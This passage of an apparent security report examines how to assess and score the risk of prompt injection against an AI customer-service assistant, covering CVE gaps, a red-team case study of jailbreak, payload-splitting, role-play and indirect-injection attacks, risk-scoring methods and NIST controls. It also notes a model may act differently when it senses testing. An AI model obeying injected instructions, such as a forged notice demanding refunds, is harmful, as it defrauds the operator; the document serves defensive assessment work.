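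CERT/CC defines a vulnerability more broadly, as "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation" of a security policy, written or unwritten. Spring and Householder, who worked there, quote this definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021). A model that pays refunds to anyone who imitates an internal notice would be vulnerable under it. The two positions differ over what the catalogue is for. An entry for a behaviour that every version has is of little help if the catalogue mainly tells people which version to replace, but if it is meant to warn everyone who depends on a component, leaving out the model could leave hundreds of companies that have built on it unaware of a serious weakness.

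NVIDIA is right that the application is often the best place for a repair, and the people who run the catalogue seem to agree that most problems arise there. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group has drafted a playbook on which flaws in AI systems should get identifiers, and emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models. But NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in a narrow definition. Its proposal also leaves model behaviour without a shared public record unless somebody creates one elsewhere.

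The channels for reporting such flaws are patchy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classed 44% of vendors as silent on AI vulnerabilities and 39% as restrictive. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe AI harm reporting as largely ad hoc and propose a separate process for flaws in AI systems. A newer platform, FLARE-AI, lets anyone fill in a standard form and send it to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find AI flaws often report them to a single vendor without checking whether other products share the weakness. CERT/CC can now examine such reports across vendors and, where appropriate, issue CVE identifiers.

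Even a well-handled vulnerability report may not lead to a complete fix. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise ways of limiting the damage.

If the retailer finds that its assistant obeys a forged notice, a CVE identifier would not help anyone else, because no other company runs that assistant. The retailer should still tell the model's developer, whose other customers may have the same problem. It also cannot conclude much if it searches the CVE catalogue for its model's name and finds nothing.

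### The American database falls behind

A CVE entry by itself does not show which flaw to repair first. Many organisations rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which NIST adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to aim to do this for every entry, but Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (*NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier (NIST, 2026).

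Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised three groups of entries in its vulnerability database: flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled them for immediate analysis. It has also shelved its backlog of entries from before March 2026, and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

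The number of CVEs has kept growing, and the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). NIST analysed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. At that pace, it would cover fewer than half of this year's.

More entries do not necessarily mean more danger. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out at the CVE Program's forum that the catalogue exists to name flaws, and that only a small fraction of them require urgent action. Still, the retailer can no longer treat a missing NIST score as a sign that a flaw is minor. Its assistant might depend on a little-known library for connecting models to tools. If the federal government does not use that library and nobody has reported an attack on it, NIST may not analyse a serious flaw in it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users request an analysis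 by email.

NIST is trying to automate some of the work with an AI tool called V-etalon, according to *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. It also asked for public comments by 13 October 2026 on rebuilding the database. ANSI (2026) reported that one of NIST's questions was whether current identifiers and severity scores are sufficient.

### Fifty attacks on a chatbot

With so little public information about flaws in models, an organisation has to rely largely on its own tests. The STRIDE-AI case study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz is a useful small example. Their chatbot, which ran on the small open model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails.

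The researchers assembled 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times, for 150 trials. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot went outside its intended scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers classified the replies independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

The researchers then removed markup (tags and formatting codes) from retrieved documents and placed the text of each email between labels that marked it as an email. The table shows their results, with the number of successful trials that each percentage implies.

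| Attack category | Before | Implied successes | After | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak: asking the model to drop its restrictions | 70% | 21 of 30 | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| Payload splitting: spreading an instruction over several fragments | 90% | 27 of 30 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 24 of 30 | 15% | 4.5 of 30 |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 25.5 of 30 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
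| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 22.5 of 30 | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| Overall | 80% | 120 of 150 | 15% | 22.5 of 150 |

Four of these figures cannot be exact, because they would require half-successful trials, which the stated rules do not allow. The simplest explanation is that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rounded to the nearest five percentage points, although they do not say so. If so, the overall rates would lie between 79.3% and 80.7% before the changes and between 14.7% and 15.3% after them, and the main result would stand. The error could be larger if they left out some trials or gave partial credit, and they did not publish the counts needed to check.

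The fall is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the three runs of each prompt always gave the same result, so that there were only 50 independent results, the 95% confidence interval for the later rate would be about 8% to 27%. The changes, or something else that differed between the two rounds, made these attacks much less successful.

It is harder to tell which change helped, because the researchers made both before retesting. Both changes affect how the chatbot handles retrieved documents, yet the success rate of direct jailbreaks, which normally arrive in the user's own message, fell from 70% to 10%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not explain this. They also do not report whether the repaired chatbot still handled ordinary emails properly, which matters because a chatbot that refused every request would have had an attack success rate of 0%.

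The retest also covered only the same five categories, and the researchers describe no new attacks aimed at the repaired system. A fraudster who found that labelled emails no longer worked would look for a way round the labels. Retesting with known attacks measures whether the repair stops those attacks. That may be enough for a software patch, but a repaired model still tends to follow instructions in its input.

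Results from one small model may not carry over to other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in the Phi-3 series were generally better at following users' instructions, which can make them easier to manipulate. Larger models can also understand encoded text that a small one can't, which gives attackers more ways to disguise an instruction. But a developer may have trained a larger model specifically to resist such attacks, so the retailer would have to test its own assistant.

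Under the case study's definition, an off-topic remark and a disclosed system prompt each count as one successful attack. The retailer would learn more by counting refunds, disclosures of personal data and harmless oddities separately.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose the retailer repairs its assistant, sends it 50 malicious emails three times each, and gets no unearned refund in 150 trials. If every trial has the same probability *p* of success, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when

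*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

If the true rate were higher than about 2%, a clean result would therefore occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 2% the upper limit at 95% confidence. If all *n* trials are clean, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the retailer would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a 2% success rate, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. At 15%, the rate that remained in the STRIDE-AI chatbot after repairs, ten attempts have an 80% chance, the same as a single attempt had before the repairs.

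Real trials, however, are rarely independent. Three runs of the same email give more similar results than runs of three different emails. In the extreme case, where each email either always works or never works, the retailer's 150 trials count as only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 2% to about 6%. If the ten emails in each of the five categories also behaved alike, there would be only five independent results, and the limit would be 45%. The true limit depends on how varied the emails are, so testers learn more from writing new attacks than from rerunning old ones.

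Correlation also affects the attacker's chances. An average success rate of 15% could mean that every email works 15% of the time, or that 15 emails in 100 always work and the other 85 never do. If an attacker picks an email at random and sends it ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 80% in the first case but only 15% in the second. In the second case, an attacker who already knows one of the 15 working emails succeeds on the first attempt.

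The retailer's upper limit applies only to emails like those its testers wrote. An adaptive attacker, who observes the replies and changes the attack accordingly, looks for different emails and is likely to find one that works. Adaptive testing has shown that some published defences fail once the attacker knows about them, as CERT/CC warned in its 2020 note.

The figures of 64% and 80% could also be too high. If the retailer blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, few attackers will manage fifty attempts, and those who open new accounts may leave traces. The figures are therefore neither best nor worst cases, and are useful mainly for showing how quickly a small rate adds up when nothing limits the number of attempts.

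### What a clean result entitles an assessor to write

After 150 clean trials, the retailer's assessor could write:

> In March, two testers sent the assistant 50 malicious emails, three times each. They used the current model version, system prompt and tools, and knew how the email filter worked. No trial led to an unearned refund. If the trials were independent, the success rate of attacks like these is below about 2% at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of the same email are probably related, so the limit may be as high as 6%. The testers did not try attached images or false warehouse notes.

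The details matter because a different model version or system prompt could change the result. For ordinary vulnerabilities, the CVE Program recommends recording the configuration and other conditions on which an attack depends, and the same practice suits failed attacks. The assessor should also keep the emails and the raw counts, so that later testers can repeat the work and see how any percentages were calculated.

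The assessor could not report that the assistant is secure against prompt injection or free of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and NIST's mathematical proof about guardrails is another reason not to guarantee security permanently. Even the limited statement above assumes that the assistant behaves with customers as it did with the testers, which is less certain if the model picks up signs that it is being tested.

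The assessor can be more definite about the ordinary code. An engineer can read the check that enforces the 200-euro limit, confirm that every payment must pass through it, and try requests just below, at and just above the limit. If the check works, the assessor can write that a deceived assistant cannot issue any individual refund of more than 200 euros by this route. The code does not yet limit how many refunds of 200 euros or less the assistant can issue.

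## Scoring likelihood and impact

The retailer knows from testing which attacks on its assistant work and roughly how often. To rank them, it also has to estimate how often people will try each one and how much harm a successful attack would do. The table shows four ways to turn such estimates into a result.

| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-by-impact matrix | Two ratings, often from 1 to 5 | Likelihood × impact | A score and a band, such as "high" |
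| CVSS 4.0 | Eleven properties of a vulnerability | A table of scores set by experts, with adjustments | A severity from 0 to 10 |
| AIVSS 0.5 | The CVSS score, ten properties of agents and two multipliers | The average of CVSS and the agent score, times the multipliers | A severity from 0 to 10 |
| FAIR | Attempts per year, chance of success, loss per success | All three multiplied | An expected loss per year |

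The matrix, CVSS and AIVSS produce ranks, in which a higher number indicates something worse but not how much worse. FAIR expresses its result as a sum of money.

### Multiplying ranks

To use a matrix, an assessor rates likelihood and impact on a short scale and multiplies the ratings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use scales from 1 to 5. An attack's likelihood is 1 if it takes significant resources and has no public tools, and 5 if almost anyone could carry it out with automated tools. Impact runs from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. Scores up to 5 are low, 6 to 11 medium, 12 to 19 high, and 20 or more critical.

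They scored prompt injection in their test chatbot at 4 × 5 = 20 before the repairs and 2 × 5 = 10 afterwards, so the risk fell from critical to medium. (The caption to their matrix puts only scores above 20 in the critical band, which would make the earlier score merely high.)

The method is quick, needs no data, and makes sense to finance managers as well as engineers. But multiplying the ratings is a problem, because a rating of 4 means more likely than a rating of 2, not necessarily twice as likely. In the case study, the score halved while the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of more than five, from 80% to 15%.

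The choice of numbers for the levels can reverse a ranking. The retailer might rate a backdoor in its purchased model at likelihood 1 and impact 5, and a flood of emails that stops the service for a day at likelihood 2 and impact 3. Multiplying the ratings gives the backdoor a score of 5 and the flood a score of 6. If the retailer had numbered the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, the backdoor would score 16 and the flood 8.

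Wide levels also hide differences between risks. If likelihood 3 means one to ten events a year and impact 3 means 1,000 to 10,000 euros per event, one risk could cost 1,000 euros a year and another in the same cell 100,000.

Ratings also depend on who assigns them. The case study's likelihood scale refers to tools and expertise, and attackers still had both after the repairs. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give no rule for converting a 15% success rate into a likelihood score of 2. Impact is no clearer for the retailer. One assessor might give an unearned refund a 5 because the attacker has completely bypassed the assistant's restrictions, while another might give it a 2 because it costs at most 200 euros. At a likelihood of 2, the first score makes the risk medium and the second makes it low. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025)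 cites research in which qualitative matrices gave arbitrary and inconsistent results.

### CVSS and its extension to agents

CVSS leaves less room for judgement because raters answer eleven narrower questions. Five concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it needs special conditions, what access the attacker must already have, and whether a user must take some action. The other six concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems that depend on it.

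Aviv and colleagues used CVSS to score their threats to the AP2 payment protocol. One threat was false information that reaches an agent before the user signs a payment. The attack works over a network, is simple, needs no prior access and requires only passive involvement from a user. It seriously harms the integrity of both the agent and the systems beyond it. These ratings give a score of 8.3, in the "high" band from 7.0 to 8.9.

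Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a table of scores instead of a short formula. To build the table, its designers sorted the possible combinations of answers about a flaw into groups and had experts compare the groups. A calculator finds the score for the group and adjusts it for the exact combination. This base score measures severity, not risk. It doesn't account for how often attackers use the flaw or how much it would harm a particular organisation, although optional metrics adjust for part of this.

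CVSS scores are ranks, although their decimal place makes them look like measurements. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the guide to a scoring tool, warns that the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 is not the same as the distance from 4.0 to 7.0. The tool therefore sorts scores and groups them into bands, but does no arithmetic on them. A fall in a company's average CVSS score does not show that its risk fell by the same proportion.

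Raters can disagree about CVSS scores too. In ordinary software, the harm from a flaw in a shared library depends on the program that uses it, so the rater has to imagine a typical program. With the assistant, it is also unclear whether the model that reads a malicious email counts as a user whose participation the attack needs, and whether the payment service is part of the vulnerable system or a separate one. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one, so users have fewer scores to compare.

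AIVSS adds a score for the features that make agents more dangerous. In version 0.5, which Aviv and colleagues used, the formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × ThM × MF

AARS, the agentic AI risk score, is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, use of tools, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context and opacity. ThM reflects how mature the threat is and is 0.97 for attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. MF reflects existing mitigations and is 1 if there are none. For the false information in AP2, the ten factors add up to 6.5, so the result is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.2.

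Oddly, taking the dangers of agents into account can lower a threat's score, because the formula uses an average. Aviv and colleagues gave the reuse of a payment authorisation a CVSS score of 8.9. With a single agent, the agent factors add up to 4.0 and AIVSS comes to 6.3, which moves the threat from high to medium. The agent factors would have to add up to 9.5 out of 10 just to keep the score at 8.9. By the same formula, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and no agent factors gets 4.9.

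Aviv and colleagues averaged the two numbers because both run from 0 to 10, but that doesn't make them comparable, since one ranks the severity of a flaw and the other counts features of an agent. Version 0.5 may still be useful for ranking agent threats, but the retailer should not mix its scores with plain CVSS scores in one list. OWASP, which runs the AIVSS project, has since published version 0.8. Version 0.8 describes agent features as a "force multiplier" and includes a caveat about treating ranks as measurements. Anyone comparing scores across versions should check both formulas first.

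### Eight raters and one set of scores

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether other people would reach the same AIVSS severity bands. One rater had scored all 48 threats in their AP2 catalogue. Eight others, from universities and companies, then independently rated threats from a sample of 25. After two practice examples, each rated five threats given to everyone and ten from one of two batches, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters chose values for the eleven CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and bands so that raters' arithmetic mistakes could not cause disagreement.

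| Measure of agreement on bands | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that matched the original band | 111 of 120 (92.5%) | Not given |
| Pairs of raters in the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

AC2 and alpha both correct for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers wanted the lower end of the AC2 interval to be at least 0.61, and it was far higher, but they acknowledge that this target comes from a guide to a different statistic. The version of AC2 they used also gives two raters who are one band apart on a five-band scale 94% of the credit for agreeing. Alpha's interval extends below 0.61, so the evidence for strong agreement is weaker than the figure of 0.984 suggests.

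Raters can also agree on a band more easily than on the individual metrics behind it. The medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. If two raters differ by half a point on four agent factors, in the same direction, their AIVSS scores will be about one point apart and often in the same band. The published figures do not show how often the raters agreed on individual metrics. Because everyone received the same threats, each with a fixed deployment, the study also could not show whether eight separate assessments would have found the same threats.

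Even so, this is better evidence than most scoring methods have.

### Fixed rules over engineering evidence

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to take judgement out of the calculation altogether. Their inputs are files that anyone can inspect, such as a project's list of software components or the settings of an automatic code scanner. Using a written guide, an assessor scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules do the rest:

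1. Each mitigation in MITRE ATLAS gets a strength from 0 to 3. This is the score of its weakest mandatory control or of its strongest compensating control, whichever is lower.
2. Each attack technique gets a feasibility from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, feasibility is 3. It is 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one at least 2.
3. Feasibility times impact gives a score for the technique, and the sum over all techniques is the project's index.

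The researchers applied this to five open-source AI projects. They used only 15 of their 62 controls, because the others concern matters such as internal reviews that leave little trace in public code. This left 54 techniques. They counted a control as absent if they found no evidence of it. Public code doesn't show how much harm an attack would do to a particular user, so they set every impact to 2. The highest possible index was therefore 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

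They then raised up to eight controls to the top score on paper and ran the rules again. The index for KServe, a platform for running AI models, fell from 198 to 184. The index for Cassava, an example application that classifies leaves, fell from 324 to 266. But the score of the worst technique stayed at 6, the maximum, in all five projects. At KServe, seven techniques went from a feasibility of 1 to 0, and no technique left the two highest feasibility levels. The whole improvement came from making difficult attacks more difficult, so it would not hinder an attacker who picks the easiest route.

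The team also made two real changes to copies of KServe and another project, vLLM, by adding an automatic component list and a code scan. One technique in each project moved down one level. The result is modest, but anyone can trace it to particular files.

Huang and colleagues used a solver to search for contradictions in the rules, and all 302 checks passed. The checks showed, for example, that every set of inputs gives a result and that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible.

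Scoring still depends partly on judgement. When two assessors independently scored the controls of two projects, they agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by a single level, and Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12, one assessor gave a zero and the other a higher score, and under their rules a single zero can raise a technique's feasibility to the maximum.

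Somebody also has to decide which controls count towards which mitigation. When the researchers adopted a stricter policy and treated every related control as essential, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements, so the index could no longer be used to tell good projects from bad ones.

Repeatable scores are useful because, if different assessors reach the same result from the same evidence, a change from one year to the next is more likely to come from the system than from the assessor. An auditor can also check how the result was reached. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, since eight raters can share a mistaken belief and a program will reproduce a bad policy exactly. To find out whether higher scores mean more danger, researchers would have to score many systems and compare the scores with later attacks and losses. Neither Aviv and colleagues nor Huang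 and colleagues did this, and Huang and colleagues say that their levels are not probabilities.

### Estimating the loss in euros

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, replaces ranks with quantities. Huwyler summarises it as the frequency of loss events combined with the probable size of each loss. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, split the frequency further, into how often attackers try and how likely an attempt is to succeed. (FAIR calls this chance of success "vulnerability", which is not how the word is used elsewhere in this report.) In its simplest form,

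expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

If the assistant receives 24 malicious emails a year, 15% of them succeed, as in the STRIDE-AI chatbot after its repairs, and each success costs 200 euros, the expected loss is

24 × 0.15 × 200 = 720 euros a year

At the earlier success rate of 80%, it would have been 3,840 euros. The repairs therefore save about 3,100 euros a year. A manager can compare that saving with the cost of the repairs, but can't do the same with a fall in the score from 20 to 10.

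The 720 euros is an average. If the emails succeed or fail independently, between one and seven will succeed in about 96% of years, for a loss of 200 to 1,400 euros. Uncertainty about the inputs matters more, so FAIR users enter ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and collects the results. If the retailer expects 10 to 60 emails and a success rate of 5% to 30%, the expected loss could be from 100 to 3,600 euros.

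*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts from likelihood times impact, adjusts the product for factors such as context and governance, and adds a simulation. If the initial ratings are ranks, the simulated range is also a range of ranks, because simulation does not turn ranks into quantities.

Frequency is usually the hardest input to estimate when scoring an AI system's risks. Huwyler notes that vulnerability databases do not record how often AI models fail. Public incident lists help only a little. Huwyler classified 133 incidents from 2025 and found that 61% involved misuse, but suspected that companies rarely disclose problems such as bias. Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate without the number of systems in use. Some losses also have no separate events to count, as when an assistant gradually becomes more generous with refunds.

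### When one success leads to more attempts

The estimate of 720 euros assumes that the number of attempts stays at 24 whatever happens. A fraudster whose email fails may give up, but one who receives 200 euros has a good reason to write again. If a single success leads the sender to repeat the attack 1,000 times, the expected loss from the repeats is

1,000 × 0.15 × 200 = 30,000 euros

This is more than 40 times the annual estimate, and the loss could be higher. If the 15% average comes from a few emails that always work, the sender has found one of them, and sending it 1,000 more times would cost 200,000 euros.

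So attack frequency depends on success, and the retailer cannot estimate the two separately and then multiply them. It can add the dependence to the formula. Let *A* be the number of first attempts in a year, *p* the chance of success, *V* the loss per success, *q* the share of successful senders who repeat the attack, and *n* the number of repeats. Then

expected annual loss = *ApV* + (*Apq*) × (*npV*)

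The second part is the expected number of repeat attackers times the loss each causes. If one successful sender in 20 repeats the attack 1,000 times, the total is 720 + 5,400 = 6,120 euros a year.

Because *p* appears twice in the second part, changes in the success rate have a larger effect than in the simple formula. At a success rate of 80%, the total would be about 157,000 euros. The repairs would then cut the expected loss by a factor of about 26, compared with about five under the simple formula. Leaving out the dependence greatly understates the risk of the unrepaired assistant and also undervalues the repairs.

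The matrix reflects none of this. The risk after the repairs is 2 × 5 = 10 whether or not anyone repeats the attack. An assessor could raise the likelihood rating to allow for repeats, but would have to guess by how much.

The retailer should record isolated unearned refunds, at about 720 euros a year, separately from repeated fraud, at about 30,000 euros each time it happens. A combined average would hide the possibility of a very large loss in one month. The retailer should also write its assumptions beside the figures. The 1,000 repeats are a guess, but each fraudulent refund needs an order, so the retailer can check its sales records to see whether that many would be possible. A leaked address needs its own entry because the harm to the customer is not a cost to the retailer unless a fine or a claim follows.

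### Modelling severe risks

Such estimates are much harder to make for events that have never happened, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid. Some laws nevertheless define these risks in numbers. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A rating from 1 to 5 cannot show whether a model has crossed that threshold, but Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that might.

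*Scenario-based estimation*, which Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the logic of FAIR to a chain of steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method, and break the attack into stages. They use historical data to estimate how often such attacks start, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how far an AI model would change each estimate, based on the model's results on relevant tests. A simulation combines these estimates into a range for annual damage. It can also identify the stages that hold attackers back most, which are good places to add defences.

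A companion study of cyber-attacks considered four ways AI could increase the damage: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each stage and greater harm per attack. It found that AI increased the risk from every type of attack, but for different reasons.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A hypothetical attack with five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. But the 50% could be an average over two equally likely cases, a capable AI model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 20% of the time. The attack would then succeed (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2, or about 16%, of the time.

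*Bayesian networks* can represent such connections. A network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with probabilities for each factor that depend on the factors leading to it. One of them might be the model's general capability, with arrows to all five stages. Analysts can update the network when evidence arrives. If they think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and it passes a test that 90% of capable models and 30% of incapable ones would pass, the chance rises to

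(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

In an earlier paper, Jackson and several colleagues proposed using networks to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The networks can also include defences. But the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly show successes leading to more attempts and then more successes. To represent this loop, analysts would have to add a separate copy of each factor for every period. Networks also need many probabilities. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs one for each of 1,024 combinations.

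### What 22 experts left open

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cyber-security, risk modelling and governance. The experts did not agree on a best method and left fairly basic questions open.

One problem is deciding how much detail a risk model should have. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be connected, and ten inputs have 45. With little data, a detailed model can look more accurate than its inputs justify, which is why many participants doubted that more complexity was worthwhile. A related problem is that a model of a few scenarios leaves out all the others, so its total is best read as a lower bound on the risk. That may be good enough for comparing defences, but not for declaring a system safe.

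It is also unclear where the numbers should come from. Tests of AI models show that a capability exists, not how often someone will use it to do harm. Experts who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are scarce. Skilled general forecasters might replace them for some questions, and some researchers have used language models to simulate experts. The simulated estimates sometimes correlate well with human ones, but this is weak support when nobody knows whether the humans are right. Using an AI model to estimate the dangers of similar models is also circular.

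The hardest problem is validating the risk models. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, which the work is meant to prevent. Participants suggested checking parts of a risk model separately. In a controlled trial, for example, novices attempt one stage of an attack with and without an AI system, and analysts compare the difference with their estimate for that stage. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the result. These checks could expose a bad risk model, but a model that passed them could still give the wrong total.

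Some participants at the workshop wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. The outsiders would need enough information to do so, but publishing every detail of an attack scenario could help attackers. One suggestion was to publish the general findings and share the details only with trusted technical bodies. Participants also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer that it sells other services to.

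There was more agreement on using several imperfect models instead of one, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank defences in the same order by how much damage they would prevent. That ranking would help someone choose between defences, but it would not settle whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold of $1 billion, which depends on the total.

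## Choosing controls and accepting the remaining risk

The retailer knows from the scores which risks to deal with first. It now has to choose controls for each one and estimate how much risk will remain. Someone with the authority must then decide whether to accept that remaining risk.

### From a finding to a control

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is too long to apply in full. For SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues picked out 100 of its controls that matter for AI. Their main table lists, for each threat, the controls for each element of the system and the risk that is likely to remain. A second table lists suggested questions for assessors to ask about the controls.

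One of the retailer's main risks is an email that leads to a refund nobody is owed. The matching threat in SAFE-AI is indirect prompt injection (technique AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS). Kressel and colleagues assign it six controls, all of which apply to the "AI platform", meaning the software around the model. The first column of the table below lists these controls, and the retailer has to work out the other two columns itself.

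| Control | Use for the assistant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Its credentials allow it to read only the sender's orders and to refund only the original card | Request a stranger's order and a refund to another card |
| AU-06, review of audit records | Staff compare refunds with the emails behind them every week | Plant an unearned refund and see whether the review finds it |
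| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Only the application team can edit the system prompt and the refund policy | Try to edit both from a support worker's account |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | The mail server scans attachments | Send a harmless file that scanners treat as a virus |
| SI-04, system monitoring | Finance staff get an alert when refunds rise unusually fast | Stage a burst of refunds without warning them |
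| SI-10, input validation | A program removes hidden text and labels the email as a customer's words | Resend the malicious emails, then write new ones |

For AC-06, one suggested question is what prevents a language model from having too much autonomy or seeing more information than it needs. For AU-06, assessors ask which records the platform creates when someone accesses sensitive information. Kressel and colleagues expect some risk to remain after all six controls are in place, because malicious text can come from any source the organisation does not control and may not look malicious.

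NIST's standard set of controls for low-impact systems does not include AC-06 or SI-10, so a company that classes its assistant as low-impact because it "only answers emails" would have to add both. Human approval, probably the most obvious safeguard for payments, is not among the six in this mapping. Kressel and colleagues recommend it under a separate threat, excessive agency, so the retailer should look up the harm it fears as well as the technique that causes it.

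To limit excessive agency, they call for human approval of all actions, which, taken literally, would include looking up an order. Microsoft requires approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions, a rule the retailer could follow in practice.

Companies that do not use NIST's catalogue can choose controls with OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO.

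### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is still preparing its control overlays for AI. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and has been called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) since 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), it will cover five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

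In a discussion draft for predictive systems, NIST (2026) chooses controls by matching them with the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, noting which ones an organisation should already have, and adapting the selected controls to the system's use. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has put in place NIST's standard controls for a moderate-impact system, though a small retailer may have neither.

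For example, the draft's entry for least privilege extends the control from people to services and AI agents. It suggests giving each automated process its own identity, with access only to the data and computing resources it needs. If the retailer's assistant shares a login with the warehouse software, nobody can restrict one without restricting the other, and the logs will not show which of them issued a refund.

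NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, last updated in October 2026, still listed only a concept paper and the discussion draft. The retailer needs the volumes on generative AI and agents, which come later in the series, so for now SAFE-AI is the more useful of the two.

### Why a model weakness stays on the list

Treating a weakness in a model lowers the success rate of attacks but does not remove the weakness. The organisation therefore has to keep the entry open in its risk register, with the new success rate and the name of the person responsible for the remaining risk. This differs from a software flaw, whose entry the organisation can close once the patch has passed its retest.

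The best-known argument for this difference is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. David C warns that security professionals who know SQL injection often assume that prompt injection is similar. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking untrusted text, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix.

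He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. For the retailer, this means assuming that an attacker could issue an unlimited number of refunds of up to 200 euros each.

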